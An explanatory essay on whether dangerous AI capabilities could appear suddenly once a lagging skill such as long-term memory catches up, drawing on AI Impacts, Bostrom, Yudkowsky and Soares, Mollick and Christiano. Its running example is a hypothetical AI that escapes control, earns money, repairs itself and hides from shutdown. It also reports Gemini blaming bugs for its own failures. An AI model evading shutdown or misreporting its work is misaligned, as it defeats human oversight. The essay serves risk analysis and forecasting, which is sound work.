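# Sudden danger from the last missing AI capability

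## Uneven AI abilities and the meaning of a discontinuity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve at different skills at different rates. The same system can outdo almost any person at some skills and do worse than a child at others. Many of the catastrophes that researchers worry about would require several skills at once, so a system may be unable to cause one only because a single skill lags behind the rest. Even if every skill improves smoothly, the danger might therefore appear suddenly, when the slowest skill becomes good enough. Some writers expect this, while critics reply that the slowest skill will also arrive gradually, or that another weakness will always remain.

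If the danger arrives suddenly, without weaker versions first, companies and governments will have no smaller accidents to learn from and less time to respond, so their precautions will have to work on the first try.

### The jagged frontier

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged", which *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) brought into use. Among tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, a language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own) will find some easy and fail at others, so the line between what it can and cannot do is jagged.

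Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the idea on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in a study published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and gave better answers than those without it. On one task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. The consultants were experienced and the work was familiar, but they still could not easily tell which tasks the model could do.

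The experiment measured people working with a model, so the bad result reflects both the model's weakness and the consultants' misplaced trust in it. Writers have since applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves. An AI system with a jagged capability profile is far above human level at some skills and below it at others.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, collected examples of uneven AI abilities for a talk in October 2025. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes 2024 models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to tell whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another example, Google's Gemini ran an online shop and sold some merchandise, then wrote a blog post blaming software bugs for its problems, though nearly all of them came from its own failure to click in the right place.

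Toner mentions that the spikes of such a frontier might grow spikier, that the whole frontier might expand evenly, or that the hollows might fill in. The sudden danger described above arises only if the strong skills keep improving for years while one hollow stays open, and that hollow then fills.

### One measured profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify a profile of this kind. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their ten broad abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They made each ability worth up to ten points and graded two OpenAI models, using tests adapted from those that psychologists use on people.

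| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

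The total doubled in about two years, but the gains were uneven. In the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and Laura Hiscott (2025) attribute the rise mainly to image and audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window, which is the amount of material a model can take in at one time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had given basic mathematics as their example of a surprising weakness in some language models, but by 2025 mathematics received full marks.

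Long-term memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities on which both models scored zero. It is the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it, such as a name from yesterday or a formatting rule from last week. Researchers more often discuss it as continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended.

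A zero like this makes the total score hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90 points and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) raises the same concern about the equal weights, and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere.

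One remedy is to combine the scores differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so that one very low score pulls the whole result down. In memory retrieval, for example, GPT-5 gets 67 out of 100 for fluency in recalling what it knows and 0 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. The ordinary average of the two is 33.5, while the geometric mean is 0.1. The geometric mean keeps a strength from making up for a severe weakness, as it can in an ordinary average. Neither measure is right for every purpose, because a system with gaps still earns most of the points on a quiz but may earn none in a job that requires every ability.

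The table is only rough evidence. People graded the models partly by judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders could reach different scores and that other weights would be reasonable. The scale is also coarse. They describe memory storage as "near 0%", so a small early improvement could easily leave the printed score at zero, and a skill that had been improving slowly for some time would then seem to appear suddenly. Reasoning went from 0 to 7 between the two models, but two measurements about two years apart are not enough to tell whether it rose steadily or jumped.

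The ten-ability scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system earns no extra points for going far past it. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That result would add no points. The table therefore shows a system's weaknesses but not how far its strengths exceed the adult level, and those strengths are what would make a late-arriving skill suddenly dangerous.

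The profile is also out of date. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the paper still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of newer models existed. In a note on a later repost of the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident of his forecast, an even chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028, but he gave no new scores. AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The exact numbers therefore date from 2025, but the general pattern seems to have lasted longer. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd uses Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, as his example and still describes AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others.

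### Dangers that need several skills

An AI system that escaped its developer's control and ran on rented computers would have to earn money to pay for them, repair its own software, and evade the people trying to switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that could do all this "Self-Sustaining AI", which they define as one that can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.

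Suppose the system is superb at earning money and at hiding, but remembers nothing from one week to the next. It loses track of its accounts, forgets which machines it has rented, and repeats a mistake that exposed it before. Eventually somebody finds it and shuts it down, or it loses its machines because a bill goes unpaid. Being even better at earning money would not help it much.

A dangerous combination is a set of skills that would let an AI system cause catastrophic harm, but only if it has all of them. In the example, the skills are earning, repairing, hiding and remembering. The lagging skill is the only one the system still lacks among those a given task or danger requires, which here is remembering.

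Which of a system's skills is lagging depends on the danger being considered. Hendrycks and colleagues also define a "Pandemic AI", which would have to engineer and produce a new pathogen, and production may require physical work in a laboratory. Their ten abilities deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so someone who looked only at the lowest number in the table could miss the missing skill that was preventing that danger.

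### Measuring a jump in years

Whether the last skill's arrival would be sudden depends on what "sudden" means. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a definition that makes the question measurable. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have needed:

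size in years = improvement from the single advance ÷ earlier improvement per year

If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and one new system adds 60, the jump is worth six years.

In the group's own example, the best rating on the SSDF list, which ranks chess programs, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress. The jump changed little outside computer chess, because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion ten years before. A discontinuity may thus be large and still have few consequences. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is useful partly because it separates their size from their importance.

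Large jumps seem to be rare. Across all of technology, AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which one advance was worth more than roughly ten years of progress on a measure people cared about, and it knew of several other probable cases. Its search was unfinished, so the count gives only a rough sense of the odds. On that basis, it found none of the usual arguments for a large jump near AGI convincing, though it regards the question as open. It says the question matters because a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, or for a single deployment to matter more than all the earlier ones.

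The definition makes an exception for the first instance of anything. A first instance takes the count from zero to one, which the formula treats as infinitely many years of progress in a single step. AI Impacts gives the example of a particular brand of scooter on its first day of production, and excludes such cases because every new thing produces this jump. The first AI system with a complete dangerous combination of abilities will produce it too, so its arrival will be "discontinuous" in this sense regardless of how dangerous the system is.

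A better test uses a broader measure for which past data exist. For escaped AI systems, one could record how long each survives before somebody shuts it down. If the longest survival time grows from an hour to a day, then a week, then a few months, a system that lasts indefinitely continues a trend. If no earlier system had lasted more than an hour, it would be a discontinuity under any reasonable definition.

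### Breaks in trend, fast trends and short times

People often use "discontinuous" for anything that happens quickly, which confuses a break in a trend with a very fast trend or a short period of calendar time. To see how these differ, suppose a danger requires a score of 100 on some skill and today's best system scores 50.

If the score is 50 points below the required level and rises by 10 points a year, it will reach that level in five years. A new training method that adds 50 points in a single release would break the trend by delivering the equal of five years of progress at the old rate, and anyone who had planned around that rate would lose the five years they expected to have.

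Suppose instead that the score has been doubling every four months for a long time. The required level is four months away, and after a year the score will be eight times what it is today. This follows the trend, so by AI Impacts' definition there is no discontinuity. An observer who had drawn a straight line through the early points would see one, and the group admits that it relies on judgment in choosing how to extend past progress. Similarly, the industrial revolution looks sudden on a chart of world economic output over ten thousand years, though people who lived through it saw growth build up over generations.

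Four months is too short to pass most laws, whether AI abilities change that quickly because of a break or a fast trend. Anyone who has measured a fast trend and believes it will continue can see the change coming, whereas the measure itself gives no warning of a break. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect AI progress to be continuous and to overwhelm the people who have to respond.

Dangerous combinations complicate this, because researchers mostly measure skills one at a time while the harm depends on the whole set. In the example of the escaped system, suppose its earning, repairing, hiding and remembering all follow their trends exactly for ten years. Suppose also that such systems fail within hours until memory reaches a certain level, and last indefinitely once it does. Survival time would then jump enormously even though every skill had stayed on its trend. Whether to expect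 such a jump depends largely on whether survival really requires that level of memory, or whether a system with half the memory would already last for weeks.

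## The case that the full combination arrives suddenly

People who expect the danger to arrive suddenly think that an escaped system with half the memory it needs would fail almost as quickly as one with none. They also think that by the time its memory is good enough, its other skills will be much better than survival requires. Put in steps, their reasoning is this:

1. A dangerous combination needs every skill in the set. A system that lacks one of them can do little of the harm, however good it is at the others.
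2. AI systems reach the required level in the different skills at different times.
3. A skill that has reached the required level keeps improving while another skill lags.
4. Therefore the first system to have the whole set will be far above human level in most of it.

Suppose AI systems become good enough at earning money in 2027, at repairing their own software in 2028 and at hiding in 2029, but not at remembering until 2035. Until then, every escaped system fails within hours. The first one to survive has had eight extra years of progress in earning, seven in repair and six in hiding. On this schedule, nobody ever builds a system that is only just good enough at all four skills. People would have had a much better chance against such a system, and they could have learned from catching it.

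The overshoot is how far the other skills have passed the required level by the time the lagging skill reaches it. It can be huge even if every skill improves gradually. The argument also doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves, as many other predictions of rapid change do.

Recent models fit part of this account well. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so skills do mature at different times. Developers also have good reason to keep improving the strong skills, since they can sell a model that is better at programming or mathematics whether or not it can store new memories.

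Those scores come from tests of one skill at a time, so they do not show that an incomplete set of skills is harmless. It is harmless only if the lagging skill is a gate, meaning that the combination has no effect without it and its full effect with it. If memory is a gate, nobody sees a weak version of the escaped system. Otherwise, less capable systems will have caused smaller trouble before the first complete one, though that one may still be superhuman at earning money and hiding.

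### Bostrom's missing insight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its fourth chapter is about how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom separates the difficulty of reaching human level, which mostly affects when the change begins, from the difficulty of going further, which affects how fast it happens. He thinks it is unsafe to assume that going further must be harder just because the system is already very capable.

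Bostrom's main reason is that one missing idea might be all that keeps AI below human level. If programmers fail to find it for a long time and then succeed, he writes, the AI "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, says explicitly that this requires much else to be ready when the last insight comes. Bostrom presents this as one way progress could become very easy, and he concludes that the difficulty of improving the first human-level AI is hard to predict.

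He gives a more concrete example from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy of it as software. This needs scanners, a way to translate the scans into a working model, and enough computing power, and the size of the jump depends on which comes last. If computing power is already plentiful when scanning or translation catches up, nobody will have had much reason to make emulations run efficiently, so programmers may find easy ways to speed up the first one that works. If computing power came last instead, the first emulation would probably be slow, and people would have some time with slow ones before fast ones appeared.

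Another of Bostrom's examples has held up less well. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that processed 500 million web pages. Its speed and memory are superhuman, and only its understanding lags. Once it understands well enough, it reads the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks and knows more than any person.

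One reader objected in the comments on *Superintelligence 6* that such a machine would already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. This is roughly what happened with language models, which trained on enormous amounts of text while their understanding was still poor. When their understanding improved, there was no large body of unread text left for them.

A machine that half understands a book still gains something from it, so its developers had no reason to delay its reading. A large overshoot poses the danger Bostrom describes only if the strong skills are of little use until the last skill arrives. According to another comment on the guide, a key insight might come after everything else is in place, but this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and one could raise the same possibility about any project.

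### Uneven skills

For years these arguments circulated largely in private conversation. Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the debate had changed disappointingly few minds, so she had started collecting the reasons for expecting a discontinuity near AGI. AI Impacts published the collection in February 2018, including an entry titled "Uneven skills".

AI Impacts explains that to replace a person at a task, a system needs some minimum ability in every respect that the task involves. By the time its weakest ability reaches that minimum, some of its other abilities should be well above human level. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe in all circumstances before anybody will let it drive alone. By then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. Similarly, the first AI to match people across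 a wide range of tasks would do those tasks much better than people in some respects.

The entry includes a picture that AI Impacts credits to the Superintelligence Reading Group. Its caption says that the first system to reach human level in everything is substantially superhuman on most axes, where each axis is one kind of ability. The entry's own text limits this to "some axes". The number depends on when the different skills mature. If nine out of ten skills mature years before the last, the first complete system will be superhuman at nearly everything, but if most of them mature within a few months of each other, it will be only slightly better than people at most things. The picture does not establish which schedule is more likely.

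The jump in bicycle safety in the car example also depends on human caution, because people keep the cars off the road until the cars are good enough at everything. An escaped AI system, however, doesn't need a regulator's approval to start earning money and hiding. If its strong skills are useless until its memory improves, that must be because the task itself requires better memory.

Another entry in the collection comes closer to this. Boats might improve smoothly for centuries, yet at some point a boat can reach the next island when the one before it could not. A boat with half the necessary range does not provide half the island's benefits. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold.

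The case for sudden danger needs both the threshold and the surplus. The first boat to reach the island crosses a threshold, but it might only just manage the trip. The first car permitted to drive also has a surplus, because it is far better at spotting bicycles than it needs to be. AI Impacts objects to the argument from uneven skills on the grounds that people can usually combine an unfinished technology with human work, but it accepts that this is not always possible. For example, a human driver can't make use of the fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

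### Thresholds and missing pieces

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title question "Probably." METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of task such systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI progress can look steady, but argue that smooth growth in a cause can still produce an abrupt change in its effects.

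Their example is nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and release more. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. If the average is 0.9, a hundred neutrons become 90, then 81, and after fifty rounds fewer than one is left. If it is 1.1, they become 110, then 121, and after fifty rounds there are nearly 12,000. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the reaction goes from dying out to running away, even though the neutrons behave the same way as before.

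Fission shows that a small improvement can have a very large effect. But it does not illustrate an overshoot, because it involves a single quantity, and nothing else in the uranium grows stronger while that quantity increases.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is closer to the case of several skills. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which change made the difference. It may have been communication, the ability to grasp abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that each had to become good enough before any of them could have much effect.

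An AI might go through such a change with a different ability coming last. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems could still be behind early humans in something like long-term memory, and then gain a great deal of practical ability "once the last piece clicks into place". They also say that poor memory and a lack of continual learning may be holding AI back in a way that never affected humans. They write that, for all anyone knows, the missing piece could be any of a dozen things.

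This is a weak basis for a forecast, as they partly acknowledge. Nobody knows which change took human ancestors over the threshold, so nobody can tell how far a current model is from its own. The difference in brain size doesn't help much either. As they note, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, hundreds of times the ratio between a human and a chimpanzee brain, and GPT-4 still had large gaps. AI Impacts also doubts that human evolution is a good guide, because evolution was not selecting for skills like engineering. The comparison makes a late, sudden gain plausible, but it is a single case with several possible explanations.

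### Reverse salients

Some AI products that people already use offer smaller examples. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", described one in December 2025 in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of the growth of electrical systems. Hughes noticed that progress often stalled on one technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Once somebody solves it, the whole system can move forward.

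Mollick gives the example of PowerPoint presentations, which AI companies had been trying for some time to get their models to make. The models built each slide by writing code. When Mollick gave his own book to Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked for a presentation, he got a sensible summary on rather dull slides. For more than a year, models had been able to do the intellectual part, which was reading the material and deciding what to put on each slide.

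Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, which combines a very good image generator with a language model that can look things up and direct the generator. NotebookLM, a Google research tool, could now draw each slide, including its text, as a single picture. Mollick had it research methods of learning and present the results in several styles, such as hand-drawn and 1980s punk. Earlier image generators were not good enough for this. Once image generation improved, the older skills of reading and summarising became useful for a new kind of work almost immediately.

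This is a real instance of the pattern, but it is small and the only evidence is one user's impressions. Whether the change looks sudden also depends on what one measures. The ability to draw slides as pictures appeared all at once. But AI could already make presentations by writing code, and those had been getting better for some time, so for presentations in general the new method was a further improvement. Mollick adds that the new slides still had imperfections and that users could not edit them.

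Mollick also describes a very strong system held back by very small gaps. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days, compared with about twelve years of labour by the usual methods. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. Mollick says these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors but were enough to prevent full automation.

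Anyone who asked only whether AI could produce a Cochrane review without help would have answered no, and would have learned nothing about how good it had become at the rest of the job. It is also much easier to enable an AI to send an email than to judge medical evidence. The argument predicts this pattern, in which an AI is very capable but lacks something that could be added quickly. But the researchers already had nearly all of the time savings without waiting for that addition, because a person could handle the exceptions.

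Mollick forecasts many "lurches", each of which leaves some work that still needs people, rather than one final jump after which AI can do everything. He thinks AI systems may never cover every human task. He contrasts this with a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI's abilities remain uneven but keep growing while human ability stays mostly fixed, until even AI's weakest skills are better than any person's. Pueyo's drawing is closer to the picture AI Impacts used, because a system whose worst skill has just passed human level will be far better than people at its best ones.

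### Why there might be little warning

Those who expect a sudden jump have several reasons to think people might not see a late skill coming, which would make it more worrying.

One reason the full combination might arrive suddenly is that companies work hardest on whatever is holding their products back. Mollick says AI's mathematical ability improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier, and he expects the same of memory, learning on the job and action in the physical world. "We won't get much warning when they break through," he writes. If he is right, a forecaster who projected a neglected skill's slow progress into the future would be badly wrong, because few people were working on the skill during that period.

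If every laboratory is trying to fix memory, outsiders at least know which skill to watch, even if they cannot tell when the work will succeed. The faster laboratories fix a weakness, the less time the other skills have to get far ahead of it. The worst case is a weakness that resists years of effort and is then fixed quickly.

If AI lacks only one key insight, as in a scenario Bostrom describes, the full combination would arrive suddenly once someone found it. He compares the search for AI to a walk through dense jungle, where travellers seem lost until they reach a clearing and find they have nearly arrived. With brain emulation, by contrast, a working copy of an insect's brain would let people estimate how much work remained. AI researchers now have many more intermediate results than in 2014, including METR's measurements. Bostrom's comparison therefore fits best where models still score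 close to zero on a skill and nobody knows what would raise the score, as with memory storage in the models that Hendrycks and colleagues graded.

Apparent failure can also hide progress. Bostrom imagines an AI with two parts, one built for particular problems and the other for general reasoning. The AI always uses the better of their two answers. Say the specialised part scores 60 on some test and the general part improves from 10 to 20 to 50. The AI's score stays at 60, so its developers conclude that their work on general reasoning is achieving nothing. Once the general part passes 60, the AI's score rises as fast as that part's. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* fairly points out that progress here never sped up, and people just failed to notice it. Testing the parts separately would have revealed it.

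In the same chapter, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on a related mistake. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, but people think of them as the two ends. An AI could improve steadily for years while everybody kept calling it dumb because it could not speak fluently or write scientific papers. It might then pass the whole human range within about a month, even if its rate of improvement stayed the same. Anyone who had waited for it to reach the level of an average person before paying attention would have almost no time left.

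Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would be a mistake to wait until AI is slightly better than people at every mental task. They compare this to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the moon, with only two days left in a journey that took millions of years.

However, their wider case does not depend on a sudden jump. They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, everyone will die. They assume only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering events until it surpasses humanity, whether quickly or slowly. They think thresholds are likely and make action more urgent, but do not change the outcome. Grace gives suddenness more importance. She thinks AI systems or a small group of people could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seems less likely.

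## The case that the missing skill arrives by degrees

Gradualists, who expect change to come in small steps, accept that AI skills are uneven but doubt that the last skill will be absent one year and fully formed the next. In the schedule where AI systems can earn, repair and hide by 2029 but cannot remember well enough until 2035, gradualists would argue that if memory was poor but useful in 2032, companies were already selling it and people had seen what it added to the other skills.

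### Replacing people a little at a time

AI Impacts answers the argument from uneven skills partly by pointing out that it applies to any case where one kind of system replaces another, not just to AI. Such replacements are fairly common, so if large discontinuities are rare, replacement can't be producing them often.

That "if" has become harder to defend. AI Impacts wrote this when it had verified about five large jumps, and then looked for more. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, of which 20 contain at least one jump worth ten years or more of earlier progress, and 15 contain one worth at least a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress on some measure. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies,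 or 24%.

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, at least for AI Impacts, which picked case studies that looked potentially discontinuous. A technology may well have a big jump somewhere in its history and still be unlikely to have one at a moment chosen in advance. If a 200-year record contains one big jump, the chance that it falls in any particular decade is one in twenty.

But the moment when a new kind of machine takes over is not just any moment. In a running list of discontinuities, AI Impacts (2015) includes the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic:

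| Year | Craft | Speed in knots | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, an aeroplane | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, an aeroplane | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7, a long-range missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The better ship and the two better aeroplanes were each worth 10 to 25 years of earlier progress. The first aeroplane to make the crossing and the first missile able to do so were worth hundreds of years. By 1919 aeroplanes were already much faster than ships, but until then they had lacked the range to make the crossing. A minimum range was essential for this purpose, because an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across an ocean delivers none of its cargo.

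This is a single measure, but it closely fits the argument from uneven skills, and it also fits the gradualists' description of how the missing skill arrives. Aeroplanes had been making shorter flights since 1903, so people knew they were fast before one crossed the Atlantic. Their range grew gradually, but the speed of an attack from across the ocean still jumped. AI Impacts had written in 2018 that it might have missed such jumps because they look like trivial first instances or happen in things that are hard to measure.

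AI Impacts also answers that people usually combine a new technology with their own work before it replaces them, with some loss of efficiency. Drivers already use computers to find their way, which is the part of driving the computers do best, and supply the remaining skills themselves. The arrival of self-driving cars therefore won't produce a jump in how well cars navigate.

If people fill in for a missing skill, its arrival could cause a smaller jump. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which takes a person an hour and an AI system a minute, and the system can do all but five of them. A person working alone needs 100 hours. If the person does only those five steps and the system does the rest, the job takes about six and a half hours. Once the system can do all 100 steps, the job takes an hour and forty minutes. Gaining the missing skill therefore makes the job about four times faster.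 It would have made the job sixty times faster if a person had been doing every step until then.

The calculation works only if the person can do the missing steps separately. This is why AI Impacts makes an exception for the computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely. If a person does the steering, every decision has to go through the person, who reacts more slowly than the computer.

An escaped AI system could get outside help with some weaknesses but not others. If it forgot which computers it had rented, a human accomplice or an ordinary database could keep the list. If it were bad at reacting to a shutdown attempt that takes only seconds, an accomplice would be too slow to help. Whether a lagging skill hides the danger therefore depends on how easily someone or something else can supply it, which the lowest score on a test of separate skills doesn't measure.

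### When crossing the threshold pays

A stand-in doesn't help when the missing skill has no effect below a certain level. For such thresholds, AI Impacts argues that if people know reaching the level would bring an outsized gain, they will put more effort into reaching it, until that effort offsets much of the gain.

AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. Below that speed, faster bullets help only slightly. Existing guns in this example fire at 100 metres a second. Anyone who can make a gun that passes the threshold can charge a hundred times as much for it, so manufacturers will keep working on one even if each gun costs nearly a hundred times more to produce.

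If the first of these guns costs 90 times as much as an ordinary one, the buyer gets only about 1.1 times as much use per dollar, because the gun is 100 times as useful. If the price later falls to 50 times that of an ordinary gun, the buyer gets twice as much use per dollar, and at 10 times the price, ten times as much. Value for money improves gradually, even though bullet speed jumped fivefold in one step.

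Applied to AI, this predicts that a valuable missing skill will come early and that the first system to have it will be expensive. Suppose the prospect of huge profits brings good memory forward from 2035 to 2030. Earning's lead over memory then shrinks from eight years to three, repair's from seven to two, and hiding's from six to one. The first system with all of these skills is much closer to being only just good enough at them, and it costs a lot to run.

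AI Impacts offers this as theory and says it does not know how well history supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in destruction per dollar. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* similarly warns against attributing the suddenness of nuclear weapons entirely to physics, because building them also required learning to produce uranium and plutonium on a large scale. In the discussion of that piece, another writer objected that choosing the right measure and period afterwards can make almost any historical jump disappear.

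The nuclear case also shows why a high price may offer little protection, since a country at war may not care whether a bomb is good value. A high price limits how many people can use a dangerous technology at first, which matters a great deal if the harm grows with the number of users, but much less if one user is enough to cause it.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on somebody wanting to cross the threshold. Customers pay for AI systems that remember their instructions, but nobody pays for one that escapes and keeps itself running. AI Impacts deliberately excludes from its counts any measure on which nobody is trying to do well, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might shoot up if one rich person took an interest. It considers such jumps uninteresting, partly because they would not have happened if anybody had cared about the measure before.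 This exclusion is reasonable in a study of technology, but many catastrophic harms fall into the excluded category.

The incentive argument still applies to the skills such a harm requires, as long as people pay for them. Suppose memory has a score from 0 to 100, customers will pay for every improvement above 30, and an escaped system needs 70. Commercial effort is a good reason to expect scores of 40, 50 and 60 before 70, but not to expect escaped systems to last longer at 60 than at 40. If memory is a gate, they still fail within hours at 69. People can watch the skill improve, but they have to work out separately which score is dangerous.

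The case for gradual arrival is even weaker for skills that have no buyers. Few customers want a system that is good at evading its own developer, so nobody would pay for intermediate versions that are slightly better at hiding. The skill might stay poor for years, then improve as a by-product of something else.

AI Impacts also considers a threshold that comes from competing with people. Where humans dominate, a machine could suddenly become much more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ in ability, and that the gap between person and machine differs from task to task, so there is no single threshold. This reply applies better to hiding than the incentive argument does. A system that can fool a careless company may not fool an expert security team, so it would probably survive first in badly defended places. But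 the reply fails if the system has to evade only the weakest defender in the world, because it then crosses the threshold as soon as it can evade that one.

### Slightly worse versions first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the slightly worse version first. He argues that a slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as great as those of the better one.

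Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He quotes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years, while doubling in four years would require annual growth of about 19%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is thus extremely fast by ordinary standards. It is slow in that a milder acceleration comes before the extreme one. Christiano also told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

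Christiano's essay argues that developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so if a missing ability would be incredibly helpful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some of it early. He therefore thinks it is wrong, though easy, to picture an early AI as a person with one impairment that gradually shrinks, with the full range of human ability appearing once the impairment is gone. He had in mind the ability to learn on one's own without limit. He suspected that developers could already have built a system with this ability in 2018, but that they didn't bother because it would have been very slow and the ability would not yet have improved performance much.

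AI Impacts mentions the objection that general intelligence may not come in working but inferior versions, just as half a word processor is no use as an early word processor. It answers that humans are a working but inferior version, at least compared with an ideal AI. This shows that weaker general intelligences can exist, but not that developers will build them first.

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano is that having most of the technology does not mean having most of the effect. He accepts that every invention has precursors, but the Wright brothers' prototypes were gliders, not slightly slower powered aeroplanes. Likewise, an AI system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have far less than 95% of the ability. Alexander also quotes Yudkowsky's example of Bitcoin, the first successful digital currency. A year before Bitcoin, no other currency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its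 transactions.

Christiano answers that surprises like these happen in areas where few people are working. One of Yudkowsky's favourite examples is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. According to Alexander, Christiano thinks too few people were working on such programs for progress to be continuous. He expects far fewer leaps like that once companies spend hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI. Yudkowsky responds that parts of a crowded field can still be neglected. In 1903 people were spending heavily on trains and ships, but that spending hadn't produced an earlier, slightly worse aeroplane.

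This disagreement matters a lot for a lagging skill. If every large AI company knows that memory is the problem and is trying the approach that will eventually work, Christiano's rule should hold, and poor versions will come first. But if the companies are all spending on approaches that will never work, a small group could find the right one, and it could work surprisingly well at its first serious trial. We can't infer much about which of these is true from a large total budget.

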